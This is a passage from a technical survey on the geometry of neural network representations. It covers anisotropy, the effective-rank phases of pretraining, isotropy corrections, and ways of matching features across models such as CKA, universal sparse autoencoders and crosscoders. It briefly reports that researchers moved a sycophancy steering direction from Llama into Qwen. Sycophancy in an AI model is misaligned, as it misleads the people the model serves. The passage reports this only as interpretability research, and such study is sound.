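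When variance is concentrated, methods that keep only the components with the most variance may also discard a concept. A linear probe may still be able to read the concept from the full activations, because an invertible linear map doesn't change the accuracy a probe can reach if its weights aren't penalized. Holmström and colleagues found an example of a method discarding too much in a published measure of how much a model's languages share the same representations. The measure first reduces the activations to the components that cover 98% of their variance, then calculates how often a token fits another language's distribution better than its own. In Qwen3-8B the score was 0.90, apparently showing that the languages' representations had merged.

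Linear probes, however, could still identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers with high scores, they performed at chance on the two components that the measure kept but reached 96–99% accuracy on the components it discarded.

### Left-to-right and bidirectional models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic in every layer above the input, usually more so in higher layers.

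The comparison changed how researchers interpret cosines. Suppose a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If activations were spread evenly in all directions, this would mean that context hardly affects the word's activations. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the same word in two contexts is less similar to itself than random words are to each other. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words from the similarity scores in that layer.

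Later work linked anisotropy to whether a model uses context from one direction or both. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, studied four models with the same number of layers and dimensions. GPT-2 and XLNet, which they classed as unidirectional, had higher average cosines than the bidirectional BERT and ELECTRA. The ten largest components accounted for up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2 but 17–24% in BERT.

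These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the training objective. XLNet learns to predict tokens in many different orders, so it doesn't clearly belong to the unidirectional group. ELECTRA learns to detect replaced tokens instead of filling in masks, and its average cosine is low partly because its activations form several dense clusters that point in different directions. Without these two models, the contrast depends on GPT-2 and BERT, which differ in much more than their objectives.

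### Rare tokens and the optimiser

In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed that anisotropy comes from the likelihood loss and the many rare tokens in a vocabulary. Let $h$ be the last activation, $e_i$ the output vector of token $i$, $p_i$ its predicted probability and $t$ the correct token. Each step of gradient descent changes the token vectors by

$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[i=t] - p_i)\,h,$$

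where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$ and all the others move away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates point away from the model's activations, and rare tokens drift together.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that this account is incomplete because the updates to the token vectors sum to zero. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, another common one 0.3 and a rare one 0.1. Their vectors move by 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 times $\eta h$, which add up to zero. The average token vector therefore never moves under plain gradient descent.

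Most language models are trained with Adam, which enlarges the updates of parameters whose gradients are usually small, including those for rare tokens. If Adam multiplies the rare token's update by ten, the three movements become 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0, and the average token vector moves away from $h$.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this explanation by modifying Adam to use the same scale for every token vector. They trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens, with three random seeds for each combination. The mean of the token vectors was 63–82% as long as a typical token vector under ordinary Adam, and 1–3% as long under modified Adam. The correlation between the vectors' cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58, while the test loss changed by at most 0.06.

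So models with the same objective, data and architecture can predict text about equally well with or without a large offset in their token vectors. Adding a vector $b$ to every token vector doesn't change the loss, because it adds the same amount, $h\cdot b$, to every score, and the softmax cancels it. The experiment measured only token vectors, so it doesn't show what happens in the middle layers.

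### Self-attention and outlier dimensions

Rare tokens do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy, since that would make models that read and predict single characters or bytes much less anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that such models were, if anything, more anisotropic than models that work with words or parts of words. Three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers were anisotropic too, whereas most convolutional image networks were not.

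Godey and colleagues suggest that self-attention causes anisotropy. Self-attention determines how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. For each position, it takes the dot products $q\cdot k$ of that position's query vector $q$ with the key vectors $k$ of the positions it can draw on, then passes them through a softmax. In checkpoints of a BERT model, they found that the average query and the average key drifted along the same line during training, in either the same or opposite directions, while attention concentrated on fewer tokens.

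A drift in the queries can sharpen attention. Write $q = \bar q + q'$ and $k = \bar k + k'$, where the bars mark averages. For a given query, the term $q\cdot\bar k$ is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax, which leaves $(\bar q + q')\cdot k'$. The longer $\bar q$ is, the more all queries favour the same keys. When Godey and colleagues added an artificial offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became sharper. Training may therefore produce drift because sharp attention is useful, although their experiments don't establish that order of cause and effect.

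The word "inherent" in their title is too strong, because two of the image transformers they tested, ViT and MiT, had low average cosines. Anisotropy doesn't require self-attention either. Ethayarajh found it in ELMo, which is a recurrent network. Mamba also works without attention, and *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the raw internal states of the 130-million-parameter Mamba model, equivalent to an angle of less than one degree.

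Some of the anisotropy in BERT comes from two coordinates. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier findings that almost all of BERT's activations have large values in the same two places. One such coordinate is enough to dominate a cosine. Vectors with 767 random coordinates of 1 or −1 have an average cosine of zero. Adding a 768th coordinate of 50 to each vector raises the average to $2500/(767+2500) \approx 0.77$, although only that coordinate is the same in all of them. This explains the high cosines, but not why training makes the two coordinates in BERT so large.

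### Why contrastive training spreads vectors out

InfoNCE gives a contrastive model a direct reason to avoid a shared direction. Because the loss usually compares vectors of length one, an offset is no longer free. Suppose a batch contains one match with a cosine of 1 and 99 non-matches with a cosine of $c$, and the temperature is 0.1. The probability of the match is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{(c-1)/0.1}}.$$

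This is about 1% with $c = 0.99$, hardly better than guessing, and 99.6% with $c = 0$. Lowering the loss therefore requires moving non-matching vectors apart. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) used this effect to make a language model's token activations more isotropic.

The pressure to spread out applies to the vectors that the loss compares. If these vectors summarize whole sentences, the loss doesn't directly push the activations of individual words apart.

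### Testing the role of the objective

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a single model, which differ from each other in fewer ways than GPT-2 and BERT do. The starting point was Sheared-Llama, an autoregressive model with 1.3 billion parameters. The next version had attention in both directions and further training on masked tokens. Two more added contrastive training on sentences, one unsupervised and the other with labelled pairs.

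Feng and colleagues found that the average cosine between random words rose in every layer with bidirectional attention, which they had expected to reduce anisotropy. Unsupervised contrastive training lowered this average, but supervised contrastive training produced the highest one. The supervised model still did best in most of their probing tests, which used probes with a hidden layer.

Even cosines can remain useful in such a model. In one test, a classifier used only the cosine between a word's activations in two sentences to predict whether the word had the same meaning in both. Both contrastive versions of Sheared-Llama beat BERT on this test. A classifier learns its own threshold, so cosines of 0.95 and 0.97 can work as well as 0.2 and 0.6 if they consistently separate the two cases.

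These results count against a simple rule that left-to-right models are more anisotropic than bidirectional ones. However, every version began as an autoregressive model and had relatively little further training, so a masked model trained from scratch might behave differently.

Models with the same objective also vary widely. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input token vectors of six autoregressive models and described GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving out the small SmolLM2. The figure compares the length of the average token vector, and the average cosines give a different ranking:

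| Model | Average cosine | Length of average token vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The length of the average token vector depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 100 makes the average 100 times longer without changing any direction. If the vectors within each model are about equally long, the typical length calculated from the table is about 98 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. On that assumption, GPT-OSS-120B has much longer token vectors than the other models, but they are not especially anisotropic. SmolLM2 has by far the highest average cosine.

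In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) compared masked and autoregressive models during training. They theorize that the vectors of frequent tokens settle into small regions. The directions in which activations already vary there would receive larger gradients than the others and so become more dominant. They first measured how far each token's vector moved between later checkpoints. In the autoregressive Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and movement. In EuroBERT, a masked model, the correlation was −0.2 at one size and 0.1 at the other. They note that EuroBERT's training data was balanced across languages, which may explain the difference just as well as masking does.

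They then compared the gradient along the main directions of early activations with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer, early in training, the gradient along the main directions was 21 times as strong in EuroBERT-610M, 59 times as strong in the autoregressive OLMo-1B, and 66 times as strong in ModernCamemBERT. EuroBERT and ModernCamemBERT are both masked models, so masking alone probably doesn't explain the weaker effect in EuroBERT. The ratios overstate the support for the theory, because the gradient of a layer's weights is a product that includes the layer's input. Directions in which the input varies more therefore tend to get larger gradients in any network.

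### Three phases of pretraining

A single snapshot of a model can also mislead, because its geometry changes during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the effective rank of last-token activations in the OLMo and Pythia models, all of them autoregressive. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

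- Warmup: while the learning rate is still rising, the activations collapse onto a few directions, and the model's output is repetitive.
- Expansion: the effective rank grows two- to threefold. Li and colleagues call this phase "entropy-seeking".
- Compression: variance concentrates in the leading directions again, and the effective rank falls. They call this phase "compression-seeking".

OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training.

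The phases coincide with changes in what the models can do. Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those obtained by finding the longest matching phrase in the training data, usually five tokens or fewer, and counting what followed it. Agreement peaked near the end of the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Li and colleagues describe these findings as mainly correlational.

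A small linear model with a softmax reproduced all three phases and suggests a mechanism. Gradient descent first separates the frequent tokens, then expands the space as predictions for them become more confident. When it later separates the rare tokens, it has no spare dimensions and must reuse existing directions. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the effective rank falls. Compression disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent or when the activations had enough dimensions for every token. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank rose and then levelled off.

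The loss therefore matters in this toy model, but its effect doesn't distinguish masked from autoregressive training. Masked models also use cross-entropy, with the same uneven token frequencies and more tokens than dimensions. If the mechanism is right, masked models should go through similar phases, but Li and colleagues did not test any.

### What later training does to the spread

Li and colleagues also tracked LLaMA-3.1-8B through the three stages of the Tülu 3.1 training recipe. The effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. It then fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

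They explain the rise under DPO by its resemblance to contrastive training. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}}, \qquad r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. This has the form of InfoNCE with a single non-match. But the scores in InfoNCE are similarities between vectors, and here they are log-probability ratios, so the loss doesn't directly require any two activations to move apart. The resemblance alone can't explain the rise in effective rank, especially since supervised fine-tuning raised it too.

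The fall under reinforcement learning coincided with less varied solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. A model that concentrates on fewer approaches would show this pattern. Each stage used different data and started from the result of the previous stage, so the objectives alone may not explain the changes in geometry.

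### Corrections and whether they help

The simplest correction is centring, which means subtracting the average activation $\mu$ from every activation. In the example with $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, it restores the cosine of −1. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which centring made language-model representations almost perfectly isotropic. Centring doesn't affect the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because $w\cdot(h-\mu)+b$ differs from $w\cdot h+b$ only by a constant, which the learned bias can offset.

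Centring makes little difference to measures that depend only on which activations are closest to each other. Holmström and colleagues tested one that counts how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Centring changed its scores by an average of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A stronger correction also removes the $d$ largest principal components. If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are those components, the corrected activation is

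$$h - \mu - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big(u_j\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,u_j.$$

Bihani and Rayz used this method because the leading components often reflect something other than meaning. In BERT and XLNet, for example, the top two strongly encoded word frequency. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the leading components by removing them, or by keeping only them, and testing accuracy on SciQ:

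| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The directions with the most variance contributed almost nothing to these answers, but that won't hold for every concept or dataset. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues found lies in the leading components of the month vectors, so removing those components would erase it. Reporting results both with and without the correction is safer.

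Other methods try to make the model itself more isotropic during training. Ding and colleagues tested three of them on language understanding, translation and summarisation, and none consistently improved performance. The most forceful method pushes the singular values of the output token matrix towards a more even distribution. In German–English translation, it raised a measure of isotropy from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 22.8 to 16.3.

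The modified Adam optimiser removed the offset in token vectors without such a loss, and its clearest benefit was on word similarity tests, which themselves use cosines. Elsewhere, anisotropy seems compatible with good performance. Among the models Holmström and colleagues compared, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were the most anisotropic by the study's measures and also the best at applying what they had learned from English training examples to other languages.

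## Matching features between models

If the training objective determines which concepts a network represents, networks trained with different objectives should have different features. This is difficult to check because each network has its own coordinates. The twelfth coordinate of one model's activations doesn't correspond to the twelfth coordinate of another's, and the two models may have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers instead compare how two models arrange the same inputs, train one dictionary of features on both, or fit a map that carries vectors from one model into the other. All these methods show agreement between models, but most of the models compared have similar objectives, and some of the agreement comes from the methods themselves.

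### Comparing whole spaces

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. Run the same $n$ inputs through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and put the results in the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Then $K = XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $L = YY^\top$ contains the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these tables, treated as two long vectors:

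$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Both tables are $n \times n$, so the models can have different widths. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations leaves CKA unchanged, but shearing them changes it. The two models in the two-bit example make identical predictions, yet the CKA between them is only 0.73.

Neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the similarities. For each input $i$, it takes the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model, $N^X_k(i)$ and $N^Y_k(i)$, and measures what share of them the models have in common:

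$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 2$, the two-bit models score 0.75, not far above the 0.67 that random arrangements would average. The random average is high because each input has only three possible neighbours.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its calibration

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they represent the same data more similarly, even when they differ in architecture, objective or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from its shadows. An image and its caption would be two shadows of the same scene. If the hypothesis is right, the training objective should have less effect on models' representations as the models improve.

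*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on these measures without being more alike. One cause is width. If the activations of two models are independent random noise with $d$ dimensions, their average CKA over $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$ instead of zero. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but it still rises with width. The baseline for neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

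Greater depth also raises the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and compute the highest score over all pairs of layers again. They repeat this many times and take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

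$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on the best rotation between two models, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed at about 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. So the models' representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how close those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

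The critique weakens the original paper less than one might expect, because that paper relied mainly on neighbour overlap and had already described the trend in CKA as very weak. A correlation of 0.45 is also still positive. But neither study isolates the effect of the training objective. The vision models included masked autoencoders, contrastive models and classifiers, which also differed in data and size, and the language models were all autoregressive.

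### What the neighbours have in common

Neighbour overlap is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that either difference could explain the contrast between their results. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. They then compute the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this share still rose with the models' ability.

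However, much of the tree is local. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the total. If two models' nearest neighbours largely match, much of their trees must therefore match too.

They then required the models to agree on distances too. For each shared link, they divided the distances by a typical distance in each model and gave the link a weight of

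$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled distances and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. As they made it stricter, agreement fell and the trend with ability flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree. Part of this is automatic, since a smaller $\tau$ can only lower the weights. At the middle setting, $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and at the strictest setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, to practically nothing. Two training runs of the same model would probably fail such a test.

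Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why neighbours would agree when distances do not. They assume that every input has a short list of attributes, such as "red" and "cup", and that a model represents the input as a weighted sum of attribute vectors:

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \eta$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes apply to the input $x$, $m(x)$ gives their weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the attribute vectors, and $\eta$ is noise. Only $z(x)$ is the same in every model. Inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in all models, but the distances between them depend on each model's weights. On this account, the objective affects how strongly a model represents an attribute and in which direction, but not which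 attributes an input has.

To test the idea, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of 30 sets of activations from language, text-embedding, image and image–text models. They then compared the models' neighbour overlap using the original activations and using the sparse features. The sparse features usually agreed more, especially between images and text. Masked autoencoders' activations agreed unusually poorly with those of other models, but this gap largely closed with sparse features. Shekhar and colleagues had used CKA and found a large difference between masked autoencoders and contrastive models. Some of that difference may therefore come from how heavily each model weights its features rather than from which features it has.

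One weakness of this evidence is that Bangachev and colleagues discarded features active on more than 10% of the inputs, which may have contributed to the gain. Subtracting the average activation, which also removes something most inputs share, raised the overlap for every pair of models.

They also found more overlap between language models and text-embedding models for common words than for rare ones. The drop in overlap was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, as expected if each model estimates its vectors from a limited number of examples. Researchers who compare objectives on rare concepts could therefore mistake noise for an effect of the objective.

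### One dictionary for three vision models

We can't tell from whole-space scores which concepts two models share. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on the activations of three vision transformers with different objectives. DINOv2 learned from images alone, by matching views of the same image and predicting hidden patches. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and the third model, which they call ViT, learned to classify ImageNet images.

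Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of 6,144 features. After standardising the final-layer activations and lining up the image patches, training repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the three models at random and take its activations $A^{(i)}$ for a batch of images.
2. Encode them as $Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big)$, which keeps only the largest few feature values for each patch.
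3. Use $Z$ to reconstruct the activations of all three models, each with its own decoder: $\hat A^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors, $\sum_j \|A^{(j)} - \hat A^{(j)}\|$.
5. Update the encoder and decoder of the chosen model.

If the feature for "dog face" had a different number in each model, the code computed from SigLIP would reconstruct DINOv2 poorly. The loss therefore pushes the models to use the same numbering.

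Thasarathan and colleagues measured how widely the models share a feature by counting how often it was active in each model and calculating the entropy of the three proportions, scaled from 0 to 1. A feature active equally often in all three models scores 1, and one active equally often in two and never in the third scores 0.63. More than 1,000 features, about a sixth of the dictionary, scored at the top of the scale. A second large group scored around 0.6, and very few scored below 0.2.

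Equal counts do not guarantee that a feature means the same thing in each model. A feature could be active on 100 patches of dogs in one model and 100 patches of cars in another and still score 1. A stricter measure is the share of a feature's activity that occurs on patches where it is active in all three models. For about the first 100 features, ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, this share was 50% to 80%. The overall figures were much lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. The three models share a core of concepts, but when a feature is active in one model, it is usually inactive in at least one of the others.

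The features found mainly in one model are consistent with how that model was trained. DINOv2's responded to geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted views, slopes, and the corners and top faces of boxes. SigLIP's responded to both things and related writing. For example, one was active on star shapes and the word "star", and another on musical instruments and printed notes. Training on captions may explain SigLIP's features, and predicting hidden patches may explain DINOv2's. But the models also learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

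A shared dictionary can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose one model represents wheels and another represents roads. Because wheels and roads often appear together, a single feature could reconstruct both passably and look like a shared concept. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their dictionary with ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on each model separately. Only 38% of the shared features had a close counterpart (a cosine above 0.5) in ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They interpret the rest as concepts that joint training uncovers and separate training misses, but some could equally be compromises like the one between wheels and roads. Two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds would also disagree to some extent, so these percentages should be compared with that baseline.

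The features most often active in all three models are better supported than the rest, because they matched the separate dictionaries more closely, with average cosines of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The shared dictionary also worked on photographs of celebrities, which are unlike its training data. It explained 75% of the variance in DINOv2's activations on these photographs, compared with 77% on ImageNet, but for ViT the figure fell from 59% to 45%.

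### Crosscoders between architectures

A crosscoder is also a dictionary for two or more models, but it computes each feature from all of them at once. It gives both models the same text, adds up the evidence for a feature from both sets of activations, and then reconstructs each model with a separate decoder. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are feature $i$'s vectors in the two models, the ratio

$$\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

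is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share and close to 1 for one that exists only in model A.

Researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to models with different architectures, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first matched up stretches of text, because the two models divide text into tokens differently, and then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.

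Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the error by 1 in each model, another feature would reduce it by 1.5 in Qwen alone, and the dictionary has room for only one of them. The crosscoder would learn the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 2, even though the other feature would reduce Qwen's error more. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had vectors in Qwen that were about an eighth as long as their vectors in Llama.

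Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that can reconstruct only one model's activations. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The design replaced the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared features with a bias towards exclusive ones. It found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

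Two tests on the real models went beyond measuring how well the dictionary fitted its training data. In the first, the researchers took a direction for sycophancy found in Llama without the crosscoder. They identified the shared features closest to it and combined the matching Qwen vectors. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The Llama direction's highest cosine similarity with any dictionary feature was 0.38, so it was not simply one of those features.

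In the second test, the researchers used a separately fitted linear map to carry exclusive features from one model to the other. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved places mostly received the top score for exclusivity, while many from the ordinary crosscoder received the lowest. Low similarity shows only that the map found no matching direction in the other model. The map may be poor, and the other model may still have the concept.

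Most of the features labelled exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Among those that did, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Qwen in all three crosscoder training runs, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama in only two, so a concept missing from one crosscoder may appear in another. Llama and Qwen are both autoregressive models that were later instruction-tuned, so these differences are more likely to come from data and later training than from the pretraining objective. The same method would work for comparing a masked model with an autoregressive one.

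### Least squares or a rotation

A map between two models needs a set of matched vectors, such as the activations $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the same texts or the vectors for the same words. Least squares looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where the second term, the ridge penalty, keeps the numbers in $W$ small. A Procrustes map minimises the same error without the penalty, but it may only rotate or reflect. It has a direct solution. With the centred vectors in the rows of $X$ and $Y$, compute the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$ and set $R = UV^\top$. If the models have different widths, the map rotates the part of the space it can match and drops the rest.

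In the two-bit example, least squares without a penalty recovers the shear exactly, while the best rotation, by 45 degrees, leaves 39% of the second model's variation unexplained. The identifiability theorems allow any invertible linear map between models with identical predictions, so a rotation that fits well shows a closer match than the theorems guarantee.

A rotation is also harder to overfit. A linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million adjustable numbers. If there are fewer matched pairs than dimensions and no penalty, the map can normally fit every pair perfectly, even if the pairs are random. A rotation cannot fit random pairs this way, because it has to preserve lengths and angles.

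### Rotating the effects on the output

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models agree about what activations do to the output. They give every word $t$ a vector at each layer that shows which change in the activation most increases the model's score for that word. To calculate it, they average the Jacobian $J_\ell$, the matrix of derivatives of the final activations with respect to an activation at layer $\ell$, over many texts and positions, including the effects on later positions. If $u_t$ is the word's vector in the output layer, then

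$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Murphy and Brostow calculated these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 base language models from five families. Average CKA between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 near the end, and it was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Width and depth could explain the increase in earlier studies but not in this one, because Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected for chance and compared layers at fixed relative depths.

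Some of the agreement is already in the output vectors $u_t$, which had a CKA of 0.64 on their own. With trained output vectors but randomly reset layers, the score was 0.57, so the trained layers added about 0.21. Simple word statistics explain only a small part of the total, since the score was still 0.72 after removing what pointwise mutual information and GloVe (word vectors based on co-occurrence counts) could predict.

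Murphy and Brostow then fitted rotations between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used them to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and "carburettor" less likely. They compared how a rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector changed the likelihood of 2,499 other words. At middle depth the rank correlation was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with the best linear map. In late layers it was 0.72 and 0.78. In both cases the rotation achieves 92% of the linear map's correlation, which measures how well the side effects match, not how strong the steering is.

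Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale. Evening out the variance in the first model, rotating, and then restoring the variance of the second raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77.

The architecture may explain part of why a rotation is nearly enough. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before the next block processes it. If a model stored its activations in a sheared form, this step would divide different inputs by the wrong lengths, and no linear layer could correct that. A rotation preserves lengths, so it avoids this problem. Angles inside a transformer are therefore less arbitrary than in the two-bit example. But this only fixes the angles within each model and doesn't explain why two models have similar ones. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the rescaling step in a small image transformer with another function, rotations did just as well.

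The vectors also transferred between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The maps were fitted on the names of almost 600 ImageNet classes and tested on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a class to a classifier's activations multiplied the odds of that class by about 20. In log-odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and closely related classes rose by two-thirds as much as the intended class. The rotation seems to have preserved broad categories more reliably than specific ones.

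The language models are all autoregressive, and most of the models in the study learned by minimizing softmax cross-entropy over a fixed list of words or classes. The results therefore show that agreement can survive changes in model family, size, data and even type of input when the loss has a similar form, but not whether it would survive if the same model were trained with a masked or contrastive objective instead.

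DINOv2 and its successor, which learned without labels or captions, are an apparent exception. Their ordinary activations agreed with those of language models, but their output-effect vectors agreed less than a baseline with random layers did (a neighbour overlap of 0.140 against 0.174). In CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, the agreement disappeared once the part that the text encoder could explain was removed. The training objective could be the cause. However, DINOv2 has no output for named classes, so Murphy and Brostow had to attach a linear probe and measure effects on the probe's output. The network never learned to pass information to this probe, so a weak result doesn't mean that it lacks the concepts.

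### Why probes and steering vectors transfer differently

With a general linear map, a probe and a steering vector need different rules. Suppose a map predicts the activations of model B from those of model A,

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}.$$

Steering with a vector $\delta$ changes $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, which moves the prediction by

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta) + b_{A\to B} - \big(M_{A\to B}h_A + b_{A\to B}\big) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta,$$

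so the map itself carries the vector across. To use a probe $w$ from model A in model B, we have to predict the activation that model A would have had, which requires a map in the other direction:

$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}h_B + b_{B\to A}\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe for model B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map.

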